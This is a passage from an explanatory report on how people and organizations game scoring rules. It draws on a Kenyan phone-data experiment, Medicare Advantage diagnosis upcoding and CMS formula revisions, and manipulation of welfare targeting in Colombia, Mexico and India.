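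Showing people the ordinary rule raised the error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) compared with keeping that rule hidden. Showing them the robust rule instead raised it by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) over the same baseline. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the second figure at about 8%.

The evidence that the robust rule has lower error is stronger than the evidence that showing people a rule increases error. In one check, the researchers excluded participants who had earlier been paid separately for any of the behaviors in the rule. With the rule visible, the robust version still had the lower error, at $4.11 against $4.68. But errors were now higher with the rule hidden, at $4.41 and $5.12, so this smaller sample gives no sign that showing the rule increased error. The hidden-rule figures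 are noisy, with standard errors of $0.27 and $0.45.

Björkegren and colleagues also chose the characteristics partly because the two rules differed on them. They acknowledge that this favors cases in which gaming matters, so a typical scoring rule might lose less than 23%.

The model predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise by over $4 once people saw the rule, but it rose by only $0.86. Part of the gap may come from the cost estimates, since a preliminary set predicted an error of $5.83 instead of $7.81. The cap on payments may also have limited the increase, and people may respond less to a rule with several weights than to an offer that names one behavior and one price. The model was still useful for ranking rules, because it identified the ones that were dangerous to publish.

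### Dropping the behaviors that are easiest to game

Björkegren and colleagues also considered restricting the ordinary method to behaviors that are hard to game. No participant faced the restricted rules, so these errors, in dollars, come from the model's prediction of what people would do if they could see each rule.

| | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, all behaviors | 3.88 | 4.988 |
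| Only the harder half | 3.60 | 4.991 |
| Only the hardest quarter | 3.62 | 4.999 |
| Robust rule | 3.59 | 4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of the behaviors that were easier to manipulate achieves almost all of the robust rule's gain. For intelligence, meaning an above-median score on a test of pattern puzzles, dropping them does slightly worse than ignoring gaming. But there was little to gain on intelligence, because phone habits predicted it too poorly for any rule to do much better than paying everyone $5. That would have an error of about $5, since the right payment was $0 for about half the participants and $10 for the rest.

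The income result supports Chen and colleagues' advice to drop manipulable features, although the ordinary rule would probably do less badly than the model predicts. A lender could follow that advice without running an experiment for every feature, as long as it could roughly rank the features by how easy they are to game.

Even a rough ranking of how costly behaviors are to change may be hard to get by asking people. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviors. The costs implied by their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. The guesses implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, but the measured ratio was 14. A robust rule based on these guesses would still have captured most of the predicted gain for income, but none for intelligence.

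### Did anyone respond to the small weights?

In the simple challenges, people's responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as squared costs imply, with no obvious minimum payment below which they did nothing. But even the lowest rate, an eighth of the highest, would have paid a heavy phone user about 30 to 125 shillings a week. The researchers also fitted a smooth curve across the whole range of payments, which could miss a small region near zero where people ignored the incentive.

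The income rule is a better test because one of its weights was tiny. The table compares the response implied by the estimated costs with the average change among people who saw the ordinary rule. The last column shows how much an average participant would gain from the ideal response, net of its cost.

| Behavior | Weight, in cents | Implied weekly change | Observed change (standard error) | Net gain, in cents |
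|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −17.5 (11.0) | 2.2 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 1.3 | 13.7 (12.9) | 0.4 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 1.8 | −6.5 (18.8) | 0.06 |

The experiment can't show whether people responded to the weight on texts received, because the standard error is ten times the expected response. But they had very little reason to respond, since gaming that feature perfectly was worth less than a tenth of a cent a week, and gaming the whole rule perfectly was worth less than three cents. The net gain from gaming a feature with weight w is w²/2c, so halving the weight cuts the gain to a quarter.

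Across all the complex challenges, 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule rewarded when participants could see the weights, compared with 39% when they couldn't. People told that the app would pay them for looking like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant. Some of these shifts may reflect the time of year, since many of the control weeks came earlier.

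The experiment also made small weights unusually easy to notice. A visible rule had at most three features, and the app listed each one in words. The app also rounded the weights, so 0.065 cents per text received would have appeared as 1 shilling for every 10 texts, about 50% above the true rate. People could overlook a feature far more easily in a credit score that used 50 of them.

### People who misjudge the weights

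*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who misjudge how much each feature counts. They put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which may help or harm the firm compared with a fully rational response. The paper's user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases.

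The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. A person is 2 points short. The rule has an improvable feature with weight 1 and a manipulable feature that is easier to change. She chooses her best response based on the weight she believes the manipulable feature has.

| Weight she believes | True weight | Improvement | Gaming | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
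| 0 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 2.38 |

If she overlooks the small weight, she improves slightly more and doesn't game at all, which suits the lender. If she overestimates it, she games more than twice as much as she should, improves less than half as much, and is still refused. Underestimating a large weight makes her improve more than she needs to.

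A weight is therefore safe from her gaming only if she treats it as zero. If she misjudges it in any other way, the amount she games changes, and she may game a lot even when the weight is small.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes, to change the usual assumptions about how people decide whether manipulation is worthwhile. In its model, people exaggerate the effort of manipulation relative to the gain, so they may give up on changes that would have benefited them. They also judge an outcome against what they expected, so the same acceptance is worth more to some people than to others. The human evidence for these assumptions comes from earlier research in psychology and behavioral economics, which can justify including such biases but doesn't measure how strong they are in loan applicants facing a scoring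 rule.

Small weights on manipulable features would not be safe even if people overestimated the effort of changing their features. If everyone perceived twice the actual effort, people in Chen and colleagues' model would respond only if they were within √Ω of the cutoff, instead of 2√Ω. But doubling the perceived effort for every feature doesn't change which mix of changes takes the least effort, so anyone who still responds uses the manipulable feature as before. If people differed in what they expected to gain from acceptance, a lender would find it harder to correct its cutoff, because the right correction depends on how much acceptance is worth.

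The Kenyan data offer a weak test of prospect theory. Loss-averse people should respond more strongly to a deduction than to a reward of the same size, yet participants seemed to respond less strongly. But few of them faced deductions, and anyone who made few calls could not cut many.

### When someone else knows the rule

An applicant who overlooks a small weight may pay an adviser to point it out. In the worked example, knowing about one manipulable feature with weight 0.1 lowers her cost of passing from 2.00 to 1.95, so she would pay at most 0.05 for the advice. Knowing about a hundred such features would lower her cost to 0.82, so she would pay up to 1.18.

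A rule with many small weights is harder to game when applicants act alone than when they can buy advice. Few applicants would find all hundred features themselves, but an adviser who finds them once can sell the information to every client.

An adviser may also be able to change a feature at a lower cost. If a unit of gaming cost 0.1 instead of 0.45, even a single feature with weight 0.1 would give the client half the points she needed. The proposition would then describe her behavior well, even if she had never seen the rule.

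Björkegren and colleagues mention a digital credit fraud that Bloomberg reported in 2015. A fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. They also cite a Colombian study by Camacho and Conover, in which a welfare rule was manipulated after it was disclosed to local officials. As far as the design shows, the Kenyan participants had nobody comparable to help them.

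### Larger stakes and more time

The complex challenges ran for eight weeks, but the researchers lost one week to a server failure. When people could see the rule, they were paid about $4 a week on average. That is close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, but it gives little evidence of how people would behave with a mortgage or a disability pension at stake. If the effort of changing behavior grows with the square of the change, ten times the reward should produce ten times the change, but nobody tested rewards that far beyond the experiment's range.

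People also had little time to learn, because they got a new challenge each week. A lender might use the same score for years, long enough for applicants to compare results and find easier ways to raise it. The analysis includes only weeks in which people accepted the challenge and uploaded their data, so it leaves out people who had lost interest.

But higher stakes could also discourage gaming. The researchers invited participants to earn money by changing their phone habits, and extra texts carried no risk of punishment. A loan applicant who fakes a document could lose the loan or face prosecution, and so might not try it even if the possible gain is much larger than in the experiment.

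## Gaming in health payments and welfare targeting

The participants in Nairobi had one week to learn each rule and a few dollars to gain from it. American health insurers have had many years to study a single public formula, which adjusts payments that will total about $615 billion in 2026. Records from systems like this show how organizations and officials respond when much depends on a score. These systems have no control weeks for comparison, however, so researchers need other ways to tell gaming from a real change in health or poverty.

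### One patient's payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, which covered 55% of eligible people in 2025, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays more for members it expects to cost more, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people.

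CMS predicts these costs with a linear formula. The features are a person's age, sex and similar facts, plus a yes-or-no entry for each group of related diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) works out the 2022 payment for an 80-year-old man who isn't on Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. (MedPAC is the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress.)

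| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and vascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other basic facts | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $1,284 | $1,284 |
| Vascular disease | 0 | $3,620 |
| Payment for the year | $8,010 | $11,630 |

One more diagnosis raises the payment by 45%. The insurer reports the features and receives the money, so the patient does nothing. Insurers look for unrecorded diagnoses by assessing members' health risks and searching their medical charts. Some send doctors a list of suspected conditions and pay for each one the doctor confirms.

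CMS fits the weights to data from traditional Medicare, where doctors mostly earn nothing extra for recording a diagnosis. These data are close to the ungamed data that the theory assumes, but they omit some diagnoses, so even a true diagnosis can lead to overpayment. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a condition only in patients whose care costs an extra $5,000, so its weight is $5,000. An insurer that searches every chart also finds mild cases, which cost it $500 each, and collects $5,000 for each of them.

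If CMS fitted the formula to insurers' own records, with one mild case for every two severe ones, the weight would drop to $3,500. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* finds in real data that a diagnosis has a lower weight where doctors and insurers record it more often, because the added patients are healthier.

### Sicker patients or fuller records

People choose between private and traditional Medicare, so comparing the two groups' average scores is a poor test for upcoding. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone in a county, across both kinds of Medicare. People switching between the two should not change the county's average unless switching changes their scores.

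Suppose a county has 50 healthy people with a true score of 0.8 and 50 sick people with a true score of 1.2. Only healthy people join private plans, and the plans inflate their members' scores by 10%.

| People in private plans | Average score, private | Average score, traditional | Average score, whole county |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.016 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.032 |

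The private plan members always look healthier than the others, which hides the inflation. It shows up in the county average, which rises as more people join private plans. Without inflation, the average would be 1.000 in every row.

Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. This estimate would be biased if counties became sicker, for some unrelated reason, as private plans grew there. It also measures only how much more the insurers record, and some of the extra diagnoses may be correct.

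MedPAC calls this excess coding intensity. It compares patients in private plans with patients in traditional Medicare who match on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution such as a nursing home, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. If private-plan members were sicker than this comparison allows for, the estimate would be too high.

Oseran and colleagues (2025), whose work MedPAC summarizes, checked this with medical records and laboratory data. After accounting for age and sex, they found that diabetes was more common among members of private plans than among patients in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet in the diagnoses that insurers report for payment, obesity appears 96% more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

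So more illness probably doesn't explain the insurers' extra diagnoses of those two conditions. But the laboratory results don't prove that the extra diagnoses are false, because doctors in traditional Medicare may be failing to record real cases.

*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks insurers' contracts by how many diagnoses people gain after switching from traditional Medicare, compared with people who joined other contracts in the same area. Patients in the highest-ranked contracts were less likely to get procedures and prescriptions relevant to their diagnoses. This could mean that some of those diagnoses had little to do with the patients' care, but a plan that rations treatment would produce the same pattern.

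Incentives also seem to affect how much health risk assessments raise patients' scores. *The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding* compared matched groups whose ordinary records showed similar health. Diagnoses from the assessments added 3.6% to the scores of private-plan members, but only 1.2% for traditional patients whose doctors belonged to accountable care organizations, which have a weaker incentive to record diagnoses. With chart reviews included, the increase for private-plan members was 9.8%.

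### What the extra diagnoses cost

MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on people in private plans than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Only $22 billion of this comes from coding. Another $57 billion comes from what MedPAC calls favorable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict even without extra coding. Other differences reduce the total by about $3 billion.

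Kaur and colleagues cite MedPAC's March 2025 projection that upcoding would cost $40 billion that year. MedPAC now puts the figure at $28 billion. It had expected private scores to be 16.4% too high in 2025 but now estimates 12.5%. Nearly half of the reduction comes from the first real data on a new payment formula, which lowered scores more than expected, nearly half from slower growth in coding, and the rest from a technical change. MedPAC estimates the cost of coding from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

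The insurance industry disputes these estimates. Buck (2026) wrote a memo, *MedPAC*, for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. The memo cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at just 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's figure for 2026 is 10%, or about 4% after a reduction CMS applies to every score. Other researchers mostly side with MedPAC, which lists several studies from 2025 that used different methods and data and all reached slightly higher estimates than its own.

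Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* that insurers gained $33 billion from coding in 2021, and that 42% of it went to UnitedHealth. Kaiser Permanente, another large insurer, recorded only slightly more diagnoses than traditional Medicare did. Differences in patients' health could explain part of the gap between the two insurers, since the estimates can't fully adjust for them.

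### The same cut for every insurer

The law requires CMS to reduce all private scores by at least 5.9%. This works much like the theory's intercept correction, but it subtracts a percentage instead of a fixed amount. CMS is allowed to cut more but never has. MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% cut would cancel the average excess in 2026.

Even that would leave most insurers with the wrong payment, because they differ so much in how they code (the problem of unequal gaming described earlier). Among the ten largest in 2024, scores ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Roughly half of all insurers, with 16% of the members, coded so little that the cut left them underpaid, while the others kept some of their gains.

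Coding also affects competition. When an insurer offers to provide care for less than the government's benchmark, it keeps part of the difference to spend on extra benefits. A higher average score raises the insurer's benchmark. MedPAC imagines three plans that cover identical patients at a cost of $900 a month each.

| Plan | Quality rating | Average score | Monthly money for extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
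| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 |

Plan B differs from Plan A only in recording more diagnoses, and it gains slightly more from this than Plan Z gains from five-star quality. An insurer that chose not to code intensively would therefore have less to offer its members and could lose them to one that did.

### Removing diagnoses and equalizing weights

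In 2015, when Geruso and Layton's study was still a working paper, Geruso suggested giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate (UT Austin, *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion*, 2015). CMS was already phasing in a formula that left out some of the diagnoses that private insurers recorded more often. MedPAC estimates that this change reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points.

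In a larger revision, phased in from 2024 to 2026, CMS removed protein-calorie malnutrition, angina pectoris (a kind of chest pain) and other conditions. MedPAC had found that the 20% of contracts with the most intensive coding recorded angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did.

CMS kept diabetes in its payment formula but gave the three levels of severity equal weight, so insurers no longer receive more money for recording a more severe form. Private insurers had been recording diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often.

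Suppose mild diabetes adds $1,000 a year to a patient's costs, severe diabetes adds $3,000, and the two are equally common. Separate weights would pay the right amount for accurately recorded cases, but an insurer would gain $2,000 by recording a mild case as severe. A shared weight of $2,000 removes that incentive, but it overpays by $1,000 for each mild case and underpays by $1,000 for each severe one. It also doubles the reward for finding an unrecorded mild case, so an insurer that stopped exaggerating severity might search harder for new diabetics.

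*Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson, 2026) compares the old and new formulas in 2024. Under the old formula, private patients' scores were 18% higher than those of similar traditional patients, compared with 9% under the new one. The new formula determined only a third of the 2024 payment but still saved about $10 billion.

The new formula also corrected for unequal coding better than a uniform cut could. Relative to traditional Medicare, scores fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points for insurers whose old scores were 20% to 25% too high, compared with 1.6 points for those whose old scores were up to 10% below traditional Medicare's. But the correction varied even among insurers with similar old scores. MedPAC describes three whose old scores were all between 14.5% and 14.9% too high. Under the new formula, their scores were 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% too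 high, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses.

### Did coding move to the diagnoses that remain?

If insurers can replace a removed diagnosis with one that still pays, removing it saves less than a comparison of formulas suggests. Johnson's comparison can't show whether this happens, because both sets of 2024 scores use the same 2023 diagnoses. The drop from 18% to 9% is the new formula's effect on a fixed set of records. CMS announced the changes only around the start of 2023, so insurers had little time to change what they recorded.

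Coding intensity grew faster between 2014 and 2015, while CMS was phasing in the earlier revision, which is some evidence of a shift. MedPAC expected another shift and predicted that the new formula would lower the 2024 excess by 6.9 percentage points. The actual difference was 8.8 points, so there is no sign yet of a quick shift.

Growth in coding under the old formula slowed from about 1.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023 to 0.7 points in 2024. Insurers may have been coding less overall, or they may have begun to neglect the diagnoses due for removal, which the old formula still counts. MedPAC thinks the pandemic years may have been unusual. Its projection of $22 billion for 2026 assumes the slower growth and doesn't explicitly allow for insurers adapting to the new formula, so the true cost could be higher.

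Insurers can still use many of the remaining diagnosis codes to raise their payments. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that had contributed most to the difference in coding between private and traditional Medicare. The removed codes accounted for 30% of the difference in how often the two programs recorded these conditions, and the remaining codes account for 70%, mainly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity. For diabetes, some of the remaining difference may no longer affect payments, because a more severe code now earns nothing extra. But 29 of the remaining codes account for 52% of the total difference.

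The effect of the removals on predictive accuracy is less clear. Savings don't measure accuracy, since a formula could cost less and still pay the wrong amount for many patients. The usual statistics, such as the share of spending the formula explains among traditional patients, measure test error. They would show what CMS lost by dropping angina, but not what it gained by giving insurers no reason to report it. Kaur and colleagues cite Rose (2016), who shows that a payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of its predictive power, which suggests that the loss need not be large.

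### Cutting further, or changing the source

In another 2025 paper, *Are Fewer Diagnoses Better?*, Kronick and colleagues proposed excluding the groups of diagnoses that private insurers code most intensively compared with traditional Medicare. They estimated that the excess in private insurers' scores grew from about 10.1% in 2016 to 17.4% in 2021, and that the 2024 formula would have lowered the 2021 figure by about 7.3 percentage points. According to MedPAC, they found that removing the groups with the largest differences in coding could eliminate much of the excess.

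This is close to Chen and colleagues' advice to drop whatever people can manipulate. Keeping such groups did better in the simulation by Kaur and colleagues, but that result depends on assumed costs of gaming. The 2024 records show that dropping diagnoses can greatly reduce the payments insurers get from coding, but they don't show which formula best predicts costs once insurers have adapted, so they don't settle the matter either.

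In January 2026 CMS also proposed to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews unless the insurer could link them to a specific patient visit, starting with 2027 payments (Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments* (2026)). A condition would keep its weight, but insurers would find it harder to claim without treating anyone. Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that commented on the proposal, cites a MedPAC finding that chart reviews and health risk assessments together produce about half of the excess coding. The rule would affect only some of the chart reviews and none of the assessments. MedPAC recommended in 2016 that CMS stop counting diagnoses from health risk assessments.

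Risk adjustment can also use patients' own reports of their health. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues, 2025) combines a shorter list of diagnoses with existing survey answers about people's health, which are harder for insurers to manipulate. The combined score also modestly reduced insurers' incentive to select profitable patients.

### Household scores in Colombia

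Many governments can't observe the incomes of the people they want to help, so they use a proxy means test, which scores families on things that are easier to see, such as housing and possessions. Families on the poor side of a cutoff get benefits. The decision is yes or no, as in Chen and colleagues' model, so any gaming should show up around the cutoff.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines the scores that Colombian officials gave households in a survey known as the Census of the Poor. After local officials learned the formula, the distribution of scores broke sharply at the cutoff, with unusually many households just below it and unusually few just above.

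The size of such a break gives an estimate of gaming. Suppose that about 1,000 households would normally have each score near the cutoff. If 1,300 have the last qualifying score and 700 have the first failing score, roughly 300 households have probably moved across. Changes in actual poverty can alter the number of poor families, but there is no reason to expect them to cause a jump at a number that officials chose. The timing is also evidence of gaming, because the cutoff alone can't explain a break that appeared only when officials learned how to calculate the score.

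This method misses some gaming, because an official who invents answers can easily lower a household's score to well below the cutoff, where one extra household is hard to notice.

The break also doesn't show who changed the answers. Camacho and Conover found that the break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading benefits for votes, although families may well have helped. It is also unclear how many of the families were undeserving. Housing and possessions are imperfect signs of poverty, so an official might have altered the score of a poor family that the formula had wrongly excluded. That would still be manipulation, but it would correct a mistake.

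### False answers in Mexico

Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, could detect gaming more directly. Applicants to a Mexican welfare program first described their homes and possessions, and officials later visited to check. Both accounts describe the same household, so a difference between them is unlikely to reflect a real change in its wealth.

Many applicants failed to mention things they owned, as people trying to look poorer would. But some also claimed to have basic amenities they lacked, which could only hurt their chances. Martinelli and Parker explain this by embarrassment, since people may not want to admit to a stranger that their home has no toilet or running water.

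A model in which people care only about acceptance would predict false answers that help applicants qualify, but would rule out false answers that they give out of shame and that hurt their chances. Shame also matters for choosing features, because if the poorest applicants are the most ashamed, a question about toilets could exclude the people the program most wants to reach, even though nobody is gaming it.

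Home visits are also an imperfect check. A family could hide a television before the visit, and the comparison would miss the false answer. Some wrong answers may be honest mistakes or misunderstandings, which the comparison counts as misreporting.

### When more criteria are harder to enforce

Adding a feature to a score usually makes it predict poverty better on honest data. But *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova et al., 2013) shows that an extra feature can make a program less accurate when the officials who apply the rule take bribes, because a more complicated rule can be harder to enforce.

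In a made-up example, an official can sell a benefit card to an ineligible family for a bribe worth 1, but loses 4 if an inspector catches him. Inspectors visit half of the families with cards and have time to check only one criterion at each home. Under the longer rule, which has five criteria, every ineligible family fails exactly one.

| | One criterion | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if officials obey | 20% | 10% |
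| Chance of catching an improper card | 50% | 10% |
| Official's expected penalty | 2 | 0.4 |
| Does he sell cards? | No | Yes |

With one criterion, the expected penalty exceeds the bribe, so officials follow the rule and 20% of decisions are wrong. With five, the bribe exceeds the expected penalty, so officials sell cards. If they sell them to 15% of all families, all of whom the rule would have correctly refused, the error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The five-criterion rule then makes more errors than the one-criterion rule, although it would make fewer if everyone followed it. This result would change if inspectors had time to check all five criteria.

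Niehaus and colleagues compared this reasoning with evidence from India, where families need a special card to claim benefits meant for people below the poverty line. They checked families' circumstances against the official criteria to see which ones should have had a card. Less eligible families paid larger bribes and were less likely to have cards, which suggests that the rules still restrained officials somewhat. But violations were so common that the cards favored poor families much less than they were meant to.

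This evidence shows that corruption and enforcement shaped who got cards, as the argument requires, but not that a shorter list of criteria would have reached more of the poor. Testing that would require comparing places that used different lists.
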